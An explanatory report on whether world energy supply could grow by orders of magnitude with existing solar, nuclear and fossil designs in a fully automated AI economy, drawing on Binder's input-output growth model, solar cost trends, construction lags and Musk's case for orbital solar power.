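# Whether energy supply can grow by orders of magnitude with existing generation designs

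## What growth by orders of magnitude would mean

World energy supply, counting fuel, heat and electricity, averaged about 19 terawatts (TW), or 19 trillion watts, in 2025, and most of it still came from burning oil, coal and gas. Growth by one, two or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) would bring it to roughly 190, 1,900 or 19,000 TW. Interest in growth this large comes largely from people who ask what would happen to the economy if AI and robots came to do all physical work. Machines that build more machines could double industrial output every year or two, and energy supply would have to keep up. Researchers disagree about whether this would take new energy technology or only many more of the solar panels, wind turbines, batteries, gas turbines and reactors already on sale.

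### Units and the present scale

Power is the rate at which energy is supplied or used, and one watt is one joule per second. A two-kilowatt kettle uses a tenth of a kilowatt-hour of energy in three minutes, but its power is two kilowatts however long it runs. Statisticians usually publish yearly energy totals, in exajoules (a billion billion joules) or terawatt-hours, and dividing a total by the length of the year gives the average power.

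The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the standard yearly count, puts world energy supply in 2025 at 600.31 exajoules, an average of 19.0 TW. That is about 2,300 watts per person, compared with the roughly 100 watts a human body runs on. The average American accounts for about 8,600 watts and the average Indian for about 850.

Those figures are for primary energy, meaning the energy in fuel or natural sources before some is lost in conversion to electricity or motion. A coal plant that delivers one gigawatt of electricity burns coal at a rate of roughly three gigawatts and releases the rest as heat. The world generated 32,202 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 3.68 TW. The two totals break down as follows.

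| Source | Primary energy, TW | Share | Electricity, TW | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 6.4 | 33.5% | 0.08 | 2.2% |
| Coal | 5.3 | 27.7% | 1.20 | 32.6% |
| Natural gas | 4.8 | 25.1% | 0.80 | 21.9% |
| Nuclear | 0.98 | 5.2% | 0.32 | 8.8% |
| Hydropower | 0.51 | 2.7% | 0.51 | 13.9% |
| Solar | 0.32 | 1.7% | 0.32 | 8.7% |
| Wind | 0.31 | 1.6% | 0.31 | 8.4% |
| Other renewables | 0.49 | 2.6% | 0.09 | 2.3% |
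| Other | – | – | 0.04 | 1.1% |
| Total | 19.0 | | 3.68 | |

Nuclear and solar plants made almost the same amount of electricity, but nuclear power is three times as large in the primary column because of an accounting convention. The Energy Institute counts the heat that goes into a reactor's turbines, assuming that a third of it becomes electricity, but counts only the electricity that comes out of a solar panel or wind turbine. Its totals also cover only commercially traded fuels, which leaves out firewood that people gather for themselves. The International Energy Agency counts more of that kind of fuel, which is probably much of the reason its fossil share for 2025 is lower than the Energy Institute's 86%. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* gives the agency's figure as 80%. The sources agree closely on electricity. The think tank Ember's *Global Electricity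 Review 2026* reports that renewables passed coal in 2025, with 33.8% of electricity to coal's 33.0%, and the Energy Institute's figures show nearly the same gap.

The meaning of "ten times today's energy" depends on the convention used to count energy. Combustion wastes roughly two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels, according to *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*, from the climate news site Carbon Brief. At that rate, the 16.4 TW of oil, coal and gas does about 5.5 TW of useful work, and an economy running on solar electricity might do everything today's economy does with about 7 TW. This estimate is optimistic, since some industrial heat and all chemical feedstock would shrink much less. The choice of baseline can change the target by a factor of two or three, or by a factor of five if the baseline includes only electricity.

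A plant's capacity factor is its average output divided by its maximum output. The world had 1.88 TW of solar capacity at the start of 2025 and 2.39 TW at the end, and the panels delivered an average of 0.32 TW over the year. Their capacity factor was therefore about 15%, mostly because of night, cloud and low sun. A well-run reactor stops for little except refuelling and can exceed 90%, so it takes about six gigawatts of solar panels to match the yearly output of one gigawatt of reactor. Doubling the world's electricity with panels alone would mean installing about 25 TW of them, which is ten times the present stock and nearly fifty times what the world added in 2025.

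### Compounding growth

An industrial explosion is rapid, compounding growth in physical production once machines can build and operate more machines without human labour. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the idea in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They describe robot factories that build more robot factories, with each round adding to the workforce for the next. Energy supply would have to grow along with production because every step, from smelting ore to moving a robot's arm, uses energy.

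Better efficiency could loosen that tie only a little. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, compares the energy that industry uses to make materials with the thermodynamic minimum. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice that minimum, and decades of engineering have barely narrowed the gap. Closing it entirely would offset only about one doubling of output, which an economy growing a hundredfold would use up early on.

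The time it takes to grow by orders of magnitude depends on the doubling time. After *n* doublings, a quantity has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *n*, so a tenfold rise takes about 3.3 doublings, a hundredfold rise about 6.6 and a thousandfold rise about 10.

| Growth | Doublings | Years, if each takes one | Years, if each takes two | Primary energy | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 190 TW | 37 TW |
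| 100 times | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13 | 1,900 TW | 370 TW |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 10 | 20 | 19,000 TW | 3,700 TW |

The one-year and two-year columns match estimates that people in this debate use. Forethought tentatively estimates that the first doubling of the robot stock would take about a year with current physical technology, though an appendix ends with "a few years". Forethought calls the piece a rough research note. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates a doubling time of about one year for a fully automated American-style economy, and closer to two for one that gives up fossil fuels. Total energy supply has recently grown by 1.4% a year. At that rate, a tenfold rise would take about 165 years.

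Growth would start slower than its steady rate because electricity is already a large industry with expensive plant. Binder expects the first doubling after the arrival of human-level AI to take about four years and the second another two. If every later doubling also took two years, an assumption added here for the arithmetic, electricity supply would reach ten times today's level after about nine years and a thousand times after about 22. The slow first doubling adds only about two years to each figure.

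Each doubling adds as much supply as already exists, so at a steady one-year doubling time, growing from 500 to 1,000 times today's supply takes the same twelve months as growing from one to two. A source that can sustain nine doublings may therefore fail in the tenth, so it helps to consider separately how fast supply can grow and how far. The speed depends on factories, construction times and a system's energy payback time (how long it must run to produce the energy it took to build), while the limit depends on fuel, land and, in the end, the planet itself.

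Higher living standards could account for the first tenfold increase in energy supply. Bringing everyone to the energy use of the average American would multiply world supply by 3.7, and Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Beyond that, most of the demand would have to come from machines. Davidson and Hadshar roughly estimate how many humanoid robots the Earth could support, and they expect energy to set the limit before raw materials do. They assume that 200,000 TW of sunlight reaches the Earth and that 5% of it powers robots that use 100 watts each, as a human body does. This gives 100 trillion robots, compared with fewer than 100,000 built so far. The robots would use 10,000 TW, about 500 times today's primary energy use.

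A thousandfold rise in primary energy, to 19,000 TW, would equal nearly a tenth of all that sunlight. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* uses 6,000 TW as the output of a solar system spread over all the world's land. That would be more than 1,600 times today's electricity but only about 315 times today's primary energy, so whether solar panels on land could supply "a thousand times today's energy" depends on whether "energy" means electricity or primary energy.

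### Existing designs, redesigned plants and new sources

Arguments about whether "current technology" is enough are often confused because people count different technologies as current. The disputed technologies fall into three grades.

An existing design is a generator or battery that companies already sell and run at commercial scale, and that a factory could copy unchanged. Examples include silicon solar panels, wind turbines, gas turbines and the water-cooled fission reactors that make up nearly all of the world's nuclear fleet. Lithium batteries also count. They only store energy, but solar power needs batteries or other storage to supply electricity at night. The Energy Institute counts 302 gigawatts of battery storage, most of it lithium, at the end of 2025, up from 2 gigawatts ten years earlier.

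A redesigned plant uses a known energy source but rebuilds the equipment with parts that engineers have shown to work but nobody yet makes at scale. The main example is perovskite film, a light-absorbing crystal layer that can be less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and panels made with it could be far lighter than silicon ones. Binder's system for fast-growing solar power relies on perovskite panels that need to last only one year, while today's installations last about 25. It stores energy in iron-air batteries, which discharge as iron rusts and recharge by turning the rust back into iron. These batteries use cheap material but have reached customers only in small numbers.

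Fusion is a new source, meaning a way of supplying energy that no commercial plant yet uses. Orbital solar power is a less obvious example, because satellites have carried solar panels since 1958. But no commercial plant yet supplies industry from orbit, either by beaming power to the ground or by running the machines in space.

Breeder reactors are the hardest to classify. A breeder turns the common form of uranium, most of which ordinary reactors leave unused, into fresh fuel. Engineers have built breeders since the 1950s and Russia has two that feed its grid, so they could be called an existing design. But no country has built many, and there is no production line that could be expanded to make a thousand, so they fit better among the redesigned plants. A stricter reader could move them up a grade without changing much, because someone would have to build the supply chain first either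 way.

The grades measure readiness, not potential. Wind turbines are as mature as anything on the list, yet Binder sets wind aside, along with hydropower, as too limited in scale to power a much larger economy. The grades would also change over time. Binder expects the assumption of frozen technology to fail within a few doublings, once AI systems far outnumber human engineers. Existing designs are still the right place to start, because a growth rate they can support does not depend on forecasts of future inventions.

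### Four positions

Binder defends the most straightforward view, that copying existing plants would be enough to keep industry doubling every year or two. Advocates of orbital solar power think large-scale growth will have to move to orbit, because night, weather and competition for land limit panels on the ground. Advocates of nuclear power argue that a much larger economy will need concentrated energy, first from standard reactors and later from breeders or fusion. Sceptics doubt that any energy source will grow nearly this fast, because cheap robot labour would not remove everything that makes power systems slow to build.

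Only the sceptics' position is incompatible with the others. A person could believe that building more plants of existing designs can raise energy supply up to a hundredfold, and that power generation in orbit or fusion can raise it further.

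## The case that copying existing plants is enough

Solar panels, turbines and reactors already return far more energy than it takes to build them. People who think copying them would be enough argue that energy supply grows slowly because human workers must build and run everything, and the number of workers hardly grows. Machines that could do the work would remove that limit. Proponents must also show that there is enough energy to collect and that an economy of machines could copy itself quickly.

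### Sunlight and energy payback

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas have influenced how leading AI developers picture the economy after advanced AI, makes this argument in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. The Earth receives roughly 10,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people use. Capturing 5% or 10% of it would provide about a million watts per person, compared with 2,300 today. He thinks fission could also supply a very large amount of energy before the reactors' heat became a problem.

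Growth in solar power depends on how quickly panels repay the energy used to make them, as well as on abundant sunlight. Shulman puts the energy payback time of the leading panels at under a year, and that of thin-film panels in equatorial deserts at about two-thirds of a year. A panel that lasts 25 years therefore produces more than twenty times the energy used to make it.

Rapid growth makes these payback times longer, as Shulman points out. Studies usually spread the energy used to build a panel factory over all the panels it will make. A country that wants to double its panel output within a year has to use that energy at the start, before most of the panels exist.

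A solar panel quickly generates as much energy as was used to make it, but takes several times longer to earn back its cost. Shulman made this point in 2020 and attributed the difference to labour and factory equipment, which cost far more than the energy used to make a panel. Automation matters to his argument because robots could reduce these larger costs.

Shulman also suggests that energy supply could eventually double in about a month, but only after solar technology improves roughly another tenfold, on top of the fall in price from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1 now. Because the one-month figure depends on future inventions, only the payback times of today's panels support the case for copying existing designs.

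### Falling solar costs

Casey Handmer, a physicist who founded the synthetic fuel company Terraform Industries, reaches a similar conclusion from prices. His *Radical Energy Abundance* (2023) describes a loop in which manufacturers learn to make panels more cheaply as output rises, lower prices attract new buyers, and the added sales pay for more factories. His company needs cheap solar electricity to make its fuel, so he knows the industry well but also has a commercial interest in the forecast.

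Handmer thinks the loop can continue much further. He estimates a market of 30 TW for solar electricity and another 400 TW for fuels made with it, compared with production of about 0.45 TW of panels a year in 2023. Prices could also fall further because panels need little material. A layer of silicon 0.05 mm thick is enough to absorb the light, and a plastic backing twice as thick could support it. He expects installed solar arrays to cost $30,000 per megawatt within 15 years, about a tenth of the lowest price when he wrote.

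The forecast depends heavily on the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. Handmer told Dwarkesh Patel, in *China is killing the US on energy* (2025), that the rate for solar was 43%. Our World in Data, however, puts the fall in panel prices at 20% per doubling over more than four decades, and Ramez Naam (2020), in *Solar’s Future is Insanely Cheap*, puts it at around 25%. Naam adds that panels account for only about a third of the cost of solar electricity, and land, labour, cabling and other equipment for the rest.

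These differences compound. If cumulative production rises a thousandfold, a 43% learning rate makes panels about 270 times cheaper, but a 20% rate makes them only about nine times cheaper. That would still be a very large fall, so the lower rate still supports the direction of Handmer's argument, though panels may not reach his lowest prices.

Recent growth has also fallen short of the pace he described. In 2023 he said panel production was growing 40% to 50% a year, which would have brought annual production to nearly 0.9 TW by 2025. The world added about 0.51 TW of solar capacity that year. Production and installation figures differ somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

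The cost of electricity from a four-hour battery project fell by 27% to $78 per megawatt-hour in 2025, according to figures from the research firm BloombergNEF in Energy Connects' *Costs of Big Batteries Are Tumbling and Can Boost Clean Power* (2026). But Semafor's *Battery storage prices drop to record low, report finds* (2026) reports that costs rose slightly that year for wind farms, gas turbines and solar arrays that do not tilt to follow the sun. One year is too short to refute a four-decade trend, but it shows that supply chains and market rules can outweigh the savings from learning for a while.

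Handmer is more persuasive on how easily manufacturers could copy their factories. He thinks the United States could build a complete solar supply chain, from raw material to finished panel, in about two years by paying existing companies to expand tenfold. Patel objected that many of Handmer's predictions describe what a country could do with the urgency of the Second World War, not what it probably will do. Handmer says solar production doubles every two to two and a half years even without such urgency. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in about seven or eight years, with human workers still in the factories.

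### The growth rate of a fully automated economy

Handmer's argument depends on engineers continuing to find improvements and customers continuing to buy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow without such improvements. He assumes that robots and AI systems replace all human labour, that every industry otherwise keeps its present methods, and that the economy reinvests everything it produces.

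The calculation uses input-output tables, which are official statistics on what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Binder reports that the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables record the machines and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

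A simple invented economy with two sectors, equipment and electricity, both measured in dollars, shows how the calculation works. To produce $1 of equipment a year, a factory needs $1 of installed equipment and uses 20 cents of electricity. To produce $1 of electricity a year, a power plant needs $4 of installed equipment and no fuel. Each year, wear destroys 10% of the equipment in factories and 5% of the equipment in power plants.

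Suppose this economy makes $100 of equipment a year, using $20 of electricity. Its factories contain $100 of equipment and its power plants contain $80, for a total of $180. Replacing worn-out equipment takes $10 a year for the factories and $4 for the power plants. That leaves $86 of new equipment to add to the $180, so the economy grows at a rate of 86/180, or 0.48 a year, and doubles in about 17 months.

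If power plants needed twice as much equipment, $160 worth instead of $80, the economy would have $82 left over to add to a stock of $260, and its growth rate would fall to 0.32. Doubling the cost of power plants slows growth by a third in this example, which is why the choice of energy source matters in Binder's results.

Extra factories would be useless without the electricity to run them, so this economy can keep growing only if it builds both together, with $5 of equipment output for every $1 of electricity. The highest growth rate an economy can sustain with its sectors in fixed proportion is called its Von Neumann growth rate.

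Binder does the same calculation for 398 sectors of the American economy, using tables for 2017. The equation *x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx* divides output among current production, replacement and growth, where *x* is the list of every sector's output and *g* is the growth rate. The table *A* gives the goods each sector uses up, *D* gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *B* gives the equipment and buildings each sector must own.

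Many combinations of *x* and *g* solve such an equation, but most would require some sectors to produce negative amounts. The Perron-Frobenius theorem shows that only one solution has positive output in every sector. That solution corresponds to the matrix's largest eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is a factor by which the matrix can multiply a mix of outputs without changing its proportions. In the two-sector example, the largest eigenvalue is 180/86, or about 2.1, which is the number of years of surplus output needed to copy the whole economy. Its reciprocal, 0.48, is the growth rate. Binder instead writes his equation so that the eigenvalue is the growth rate.

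With free labour and today's working hours, Binder finds a growth rate of 0.61 a year. The rate rises to 0.85 at what the US Census Bureau calls emergency capacity, with plants running day and night except for realistic maintenance, and to 1.38 if no machine ever stops. He expects robot factories to fall between the last two figures, and uses emergency capacity for most of his results.

Binder accounts for the cost of robots and computers by adding a sector for each. He assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock, doing the work of about four people. At a wage of $30 an hour, it would repay its cost in six weeks. A $425,000 share of a data centre, built around a server with eight AI chips, replaces about 130 workers. These costs lower the growth rate only from 0.85 to 0.79. The fastest-growing economy would spend 1.4% of its output on robots and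 0.5% on data centres, compared with nearly 20% on construction and 17% on machinery.

Binder's summary for general readers understates how much these costs matter. He writes there that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but in Part 1 such an increase cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from under eleven months to eighteen. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast, but the cost of robots would matter about as much as the choice between fossil fuels and solar power.

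### Growth with different power supplies

The rate of 0.79 is for an economy that keeps using fossil fuels much as it does now. To see what would happen without them, Binder replaces the whole power supply with one technology at a time. He breaks down the cost of each kind of plant into the goods needed to build it, such as electronics for panels and metal for wind towers. He also replaces the oil, gas and coal that other industries buy with electricity, at one unit of electricity for every three units of fuel. This raises electricity demand by 42%.

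The table converts his rates into doubling times (0.693 divided by the rate) and times to grow tenfold (2.303 divided by the rate).

| Power supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time, years | Tenfold growth, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels as now | 0.79 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Oil and gas cost five times as much | 0.58 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Solar without storage, 2030 costs | 0.68 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Nuclear, 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
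| Solar with four-hour batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 | 6.2 |

A solar economy with batteries would grow a little more than half as fast as one that could burn fossil fuels at today's cost, because panels and batteries need more equipment for each unit of energy. Batteries account for most of the difference, since solar power supports a growth rate of 0.68 without storage and 0.45 with four hours of storage. A grid powered only by solar would need more than four hours of storage, so its growth rate would probably be below 0.45.

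The rate of 0.45 also assumes some technical progress. Binder describes his calculation as holding technology fixed, but this figure uses costs that the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory projects for 2030. With 2023 costs, the solar rate is 0.37 and tenfold growth takes about a year longer. The nuclear rate rises only from 0.48 to 0.50 between the 2023 and 2030 costs. How solar compares with nuclear therefore depends partly on whether solar and battery costs keep falling, so Handmer's argument is relevant here too.

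Even the lowest rate in the table is more than 25 times today's growth rate. At 0.37 a year, energy supply could grow a hundredfold in about twelve years if the economy sustained that rate and spent nothing on consumption.

### Construction lags

All these rates assume that a new plant starts generating power as soon as the economy has produced the materials for it. Real plants take time to build, and in a fast-growing economy the delay sacrifices a lot of growth. If the economy would otherwise double every ten months, materials that sit on a building site for two years could have doubled more than twice.

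The effect is easiest to see with a single sector. Let *r* be the growth rate with no delay, and let *L* be the construction lag in years. Capital that starts work today comes from the output of *L* years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(*gL*), where *g* is the actual growth rate. So *g* equals *r* divided by that factor, or

*g* × e^(*gL*) = *r*.

The equation can't easily be rearranged to solve for *g*, but *g* can be found quickly by trial and error. With *r* at 0.79 and a lag of one year, *g* is 0.49, since 0.49 × e^0.49 is about 0.8. The next table gives doubling times for the fossil-fuel economy and for solar with batteries at 2030 costs.

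| Average lag, years | Doubling time from a rate of 0.79, years | Doubling time from a rate of 0.45, years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

This one-sector equation comes close to Binder's full model. Binder finds that growth falls from 0.79 to 0.66 with a lag of six months for structures and about five weeks for equipment. The equation gives 0.65 for the average of the two lags, 0.3 years.

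Long construction lags also reduce the advantage of cheap equipment. Without a lag, the fossil-fuel economy grows about 75% faster than the solar one. With a five-year lag it grows only about 30% faster, because the same delay slows both. Anything that takes years to build would hold back growth even if robots made it almost free, and a technology that is quick to build could allow faster growth despite needing more equipment.

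Binder expects lags to be short. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and he thinks robot crews working day and night could finish most structures in three to six months. The average lag would be about half the construction time, since the last materials arrive just before the plant opens. These figures are plausible for factories and perhaps for solar farms, but they are far shorter than the recorded construction times for large reactors. They also leave out the queues for equipment such as gas turbines, which Binder treats as temporary.

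### The transition from today's economy

An economy built for maximum growth would devote about 16 times as large a share of its output to machinery as the United States does, and 11 times as large a share to basic metals. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* (2026), Binder estimates how long the transition to such an economy would take, using a computer to search for the fastest path from today's output, sector by sector, without letting consumption fall below its present level.

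Machinery and metal production double within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would require. Utilities, which include electricity, are the slowest essential industry to double, because their size leaves little spare output to redirect towards them. They double in 2.4 years if plants run around the clock and construction takes no time. Realistic lags bring Binder's estimate to four years.

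Binder finds that if half of output goes to investment and the lag is six months, utilities double after 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later. The second doubling is faster because by then the economy has the machinery and metal industries it needs. If investment stays near today's share of about 30% and the lag is a full year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

The transition can start with a small fraction of today's economy. Binder also works through a simpler case, in which investors divert some of a country's output to a separate robot economy that then reinvests everything it produces. Diverting 13% of output a year, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, doubles total output in about five years. Diverting only 0.1% takes about twelve years, just seven years longer, because compounding makes up most of the difference.

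The estimate of four years followed by two is probably too short for solar power. The transition model assumes that every sector keeps its present methods, so the American power industry would copy its current mix of plants, including its gas and coal plants and their fuel supply. Replacing that mix with panels and batteries while also doubling its output would take more equipment when equipment was scarcest. Copying can deliver the fastest transition or an early end to fossil fuels, but Binder's numbers do not show that it can deliver both.

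### How much depends on the assumptions

The American rate is typical of rich countries. Binder repeats the free-labour calculation with coarser tables for 18 of them. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The American rate is also 0.54 on these tables, compared with 0.61 on the detailed ones. The comparison omits China, which by Patel's count makes about twenty times as many solar panels a year as the United States, so a calculation based on Chinese factories would be a better guide to how fast the solar industry could copy itself.

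A more serious weakness is that sector averages can hide shortages of particular products. A table may show that power companies buy electrical equipment, but not that one kind of transformer is much harder to produce than the rest. Handmer expects growing data centres to run short of transformers and turbines well before panels. Producers in an economy that reinvested everything would have strong reasons to expand those industries, so such shortages seem more likely to delay growth than to end it. But several delays in a row could matter as much as the lags in Binder's model.

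The single-technology rows also leave out the transmission lines and backup plants that a grid needs. But a real grid would combine sources, and a mixture of solar, wind and nuclear power would need less storage than solar alone. These omissions have opposite effects, and the table doesn't show which is larger.

The estimate is probably too low because it assumes fixed production methods. Today's factories use a lot of machinery to save on expensive human labour, and they pay for offices, drivers' cabs and canteens that robots would not need. Binder argues that an automated economy would grow much faster once it could change these methods. His later estimates allow it to drop the spaces built for people, use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to older methods that need more labour but less machinery. A 1947 steel mill staffed by robots could be a better choice than a modern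 one. With these changes, he puts the maximum growth rate at 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

This range is less certain than the original estimate because it relies on comparing industrial prices across seventy years and on guesses about how flimsy a machine can be and still be useful. It also starts from an economy with fossil fuels, so an all-electric one might gain less. Removing offices is a plausible saving, but it would be small for solar farms, which have few offices.

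The share of output reinvested affects growth more than most of the technical assumptions do. An economy that consumed half its output would grow about half as fast. For solar power with batteries at 2023 costs, an average lag of 0.3 years and half of output reinvested, the one-sector equation gives a doubling time of about four years and tenfold growth in about 13. That is several times slower than the headline figure of a year per doubling, but more than ten times faster than the present rate, at which tenfold growth would take 165 years.

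None of these adjustments can replace the assumption of full automation. If people still had to do some essential jobs, a shortage of workers would eventually limit growth. Binder replies that the limit would be distant. If one task in twenty still needed a human, everyone could move to those tasks and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. That would cover a tenfold increase in energy supply but not a hundredfold one, so machines would have to take over the last few tasks before supply grew that much. His reply also assumes that any worker can do any of the remaining jobs, which is doubtful if those jobs include inspecting reactors or repairing high-voltage lines.

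Binder's calculation gives the speed that production methods allow, but doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to build such an economy. An editorial note on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, criticises his analysis for showing that an industrial explosion is possible while leaving its likelihood largely unaddressed. Binder does give competition as a reason to expect one. A country that allowed robot factories would soon have a much larger industrial base than its rivals, and a US state that banned them would lose investment to its neighbours. This is a good argument that somebody would try, but weaker evidence about speed, because governments that want the factories may still take years to approve the land, power lines and plants for them.

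## The case for putting solar power in orbit

Elon Musk thinks building in orbit is the way around slow approvals on the ground. He made this case in February 2026 when Patel and John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, interviewed him on Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint. Musk had a large commercial interest in the idea because he runs the rocket company SpaceX, which had just taken over his AI company, xAI, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

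### Musk's argument

Musk argues that the output of AI chips is growing exponentially while electricity supply outside China is nearly flat, so owners will soon have chips they can't turn on. A utility can spend a year just studying a request for a large connection, and a company that builds its own gas plant has to wait for turbine blades.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for investors, reports that US electricity generation grew by 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, about half the Chinese rate. The slow growth before 2023 is weaker evidence of a limit on supply than it looks, because American demand was also flat and utilities had little reason to build.

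His second point is that a panel collects more energy in orbit. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, compared with the 1,000 watts used to rate panels, and in a suitable orbit it is almost never interrupted. A panel there can produce about 1.36 times its rated output around the clock. On the ground, panels average 15% of their rating worldwide and about 25% at a good site. An orbital panel therefore produces about nine times as much as an average panel on the ground and five times as much as one at a good site, so Musk's figure of five times is fair. It also needs no battery for the night and no heavy glass to survive hail.

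Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months, and probably closer to 30, which means between August 2028 and February 2029. In June, SpaceX told investors that it expected to start deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028". For his prediction to hold, the satellites would have to run AI more cheaply than data centres on the ground almost as soon as they were deployed.

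Whether solar power would be cheaper in orbit depends mostly on the price of launch. On the ground, one kilowatt of steady power takes four kilowatts of panels at a good site, which cost about $1,100 at the price Musk quoted for Chinese cells. It also takes about 16 kilowatt-hours of storage, or $1,600 if storage costs $100 per kilowatt-hour. In orbit, the panels would cost about $200 and no storage would be needed, which saves $2,500. SpaceX plans satellites that carry 100 kilowatts per tonne, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. At that weight, the saving disappears once launch costs more than $250 per kilogram.

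That threshold is too high, because satellites wear out sooner than solar farms. If a satellite lasts ten years and a solar farm 25, the break-even price falls to roughly $100 to $150 per kilogram, even if the solar farm's batteries have to be replaced once. SpaceX's public target for its new Starship rocket is $100 per kilogram, according to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*. Launches on its first Falcon 9 rockets cost about $2,700 per kilogram in 2010. Orbital power could compete if Starship meets its target, but that would leave little money for radiators and the rest of the satellite.

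Patel objected that energy is only 10% to 15% of the cost of owning a data centre, and that most of the rest is chips, which nobody can repair in orbit. Even free electricity would therefore save at most 15%. If chips make up 60% of the cost, cutting their working life from five years to four would raise the total by 15% and cancel that saving. Musk answered that modern chips are reliable once ground tests have caught the early failures, and that the real problem is getting power at all.

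This is the better version of his argument, since an idle chip earns nothing and its owner would pay a lot to get power sooner. But the owner could also buy expensive power on the ground, such as solar panels with far more batteries than usual. The case for orbit then depends on satellites being quicker to deploy than these ground systems, as well as on their cost.

### Launches from Earth

Patel estimated that putting 100 gigawatts into orbit would take about 10,000 Starship launches, and Musk agreed. That is 10 megawatts per launch. SpaceX designed the current Starship to carry 100 tonnes, so each tonne would have to supply 100 kilowatts, which matches the figure in SpaceX's plans. The company's first design, the AI1 satellite it unveiled in June, would supply about 70 kilowatts per tonne (TechSpot, 2026).

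| Power added per year | Mass at 100 kW per tonne | Launches at 100 kW per tonne | Launches at 70 kW per tonne | Time between launches at 100 kW per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GW | 1 million tonnes | 10,000 | 14,000 | 53 minutes |
| 300 GW | 3 million tonnes | 30,000 | 43,000 | 18 minutes |
| 1 TW | 10 million tonnes | 100,000 | 143,000 | 5 minutes |

Musk expects to launch a few hundred gigawatts a year within five years. He compares the launch rate to that of airlines, and thinks 20 or 30 Starships could together make 10,000 flights a year if each flew about every 30 hours. SpaceX hopes later versions will carry twice as much, which would halve the number of launches needed.

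The present launch rate is far lower. SpaceX made a record 165 orbital launches in 2025, according to *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (Ma, 2026). By March 2026 it had put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit in total, less than 1% of the million tonnes that 100 gigawatts would need each year.

Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*) and did so again on 13 November. Both flights carried working Starlink internet satellites, and both boosters came down in the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX had meant to catch the second booster at the launch tower but called off the attempt (Dinner, 2026, *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*). The company had already caught three boosters of an earlier version and flown two of them again. A price of $100 per kilogram depends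 on routinely catching and reflying both stages.

Launches also need permits. According to *Starmind* (Canales, 2026), regulators have so far approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year across three sites. Those launches could lift 1 to 1.5 gigawatts a year, while the solar panels installed on the ground worldwide in 2025 will produce an average of about 77 gigawatts.

Musk thinks launches from Earth could reach about a terawatt a year before rocket fuel became hard to supply. At 10 megawatts per launch, that would take 100,000 launches a year. A Starship and its booster hold roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, so those launches would burn about 3% as much gas as the world uses now. That would strain supply but not set a firm limit. The fuel wouldn't ruin the energy balance either, because each launch's satellites would need about two months to generate as much energy as its methane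 contained.

Wear sets a tighter limit, because a fleet stops growing once old satellites fail as fast as new ones arrive. If launches add a terawatt of capacity a year and satellites last ten years, the fleet stops growing at 10 TW, which is 2.7 times the world's present electricity supply but only about half its primary energy supply. Launching ten times as much each year would take a third of the world's gas supply and a rocket launch every 32 seconds. Launches from Earth could add a great deal of power, but they are a poor way to increase supply a hundredfold.

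### Launches from the Moon

Musk plans to go further by manufacturing on the Moon. Lunar soil is about a fifth silicon and also contains aluminium, so factories there could make solar cells and radiators and import only the chips, which are light. A mass driver, an electromagnetic track that accelerates cargo without a rocket, would launch finished satellites into space at 2.5 kilometres per second. He thinks this could add a petawatt (PW), or 1,000 TW, each year.

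Launching a satellite takes little energy compared with what it generates. At that speed each kilogram carries about 3 megajoules of kinetic energy, which a satellite producing 100 watts per kilogram would generate in under nine hours. A petawatt of satellites would weigh 10 billion tonnes, about five times the world's annual steel production, and launching them all in one year would take about a terawatt of continuous power before losses.

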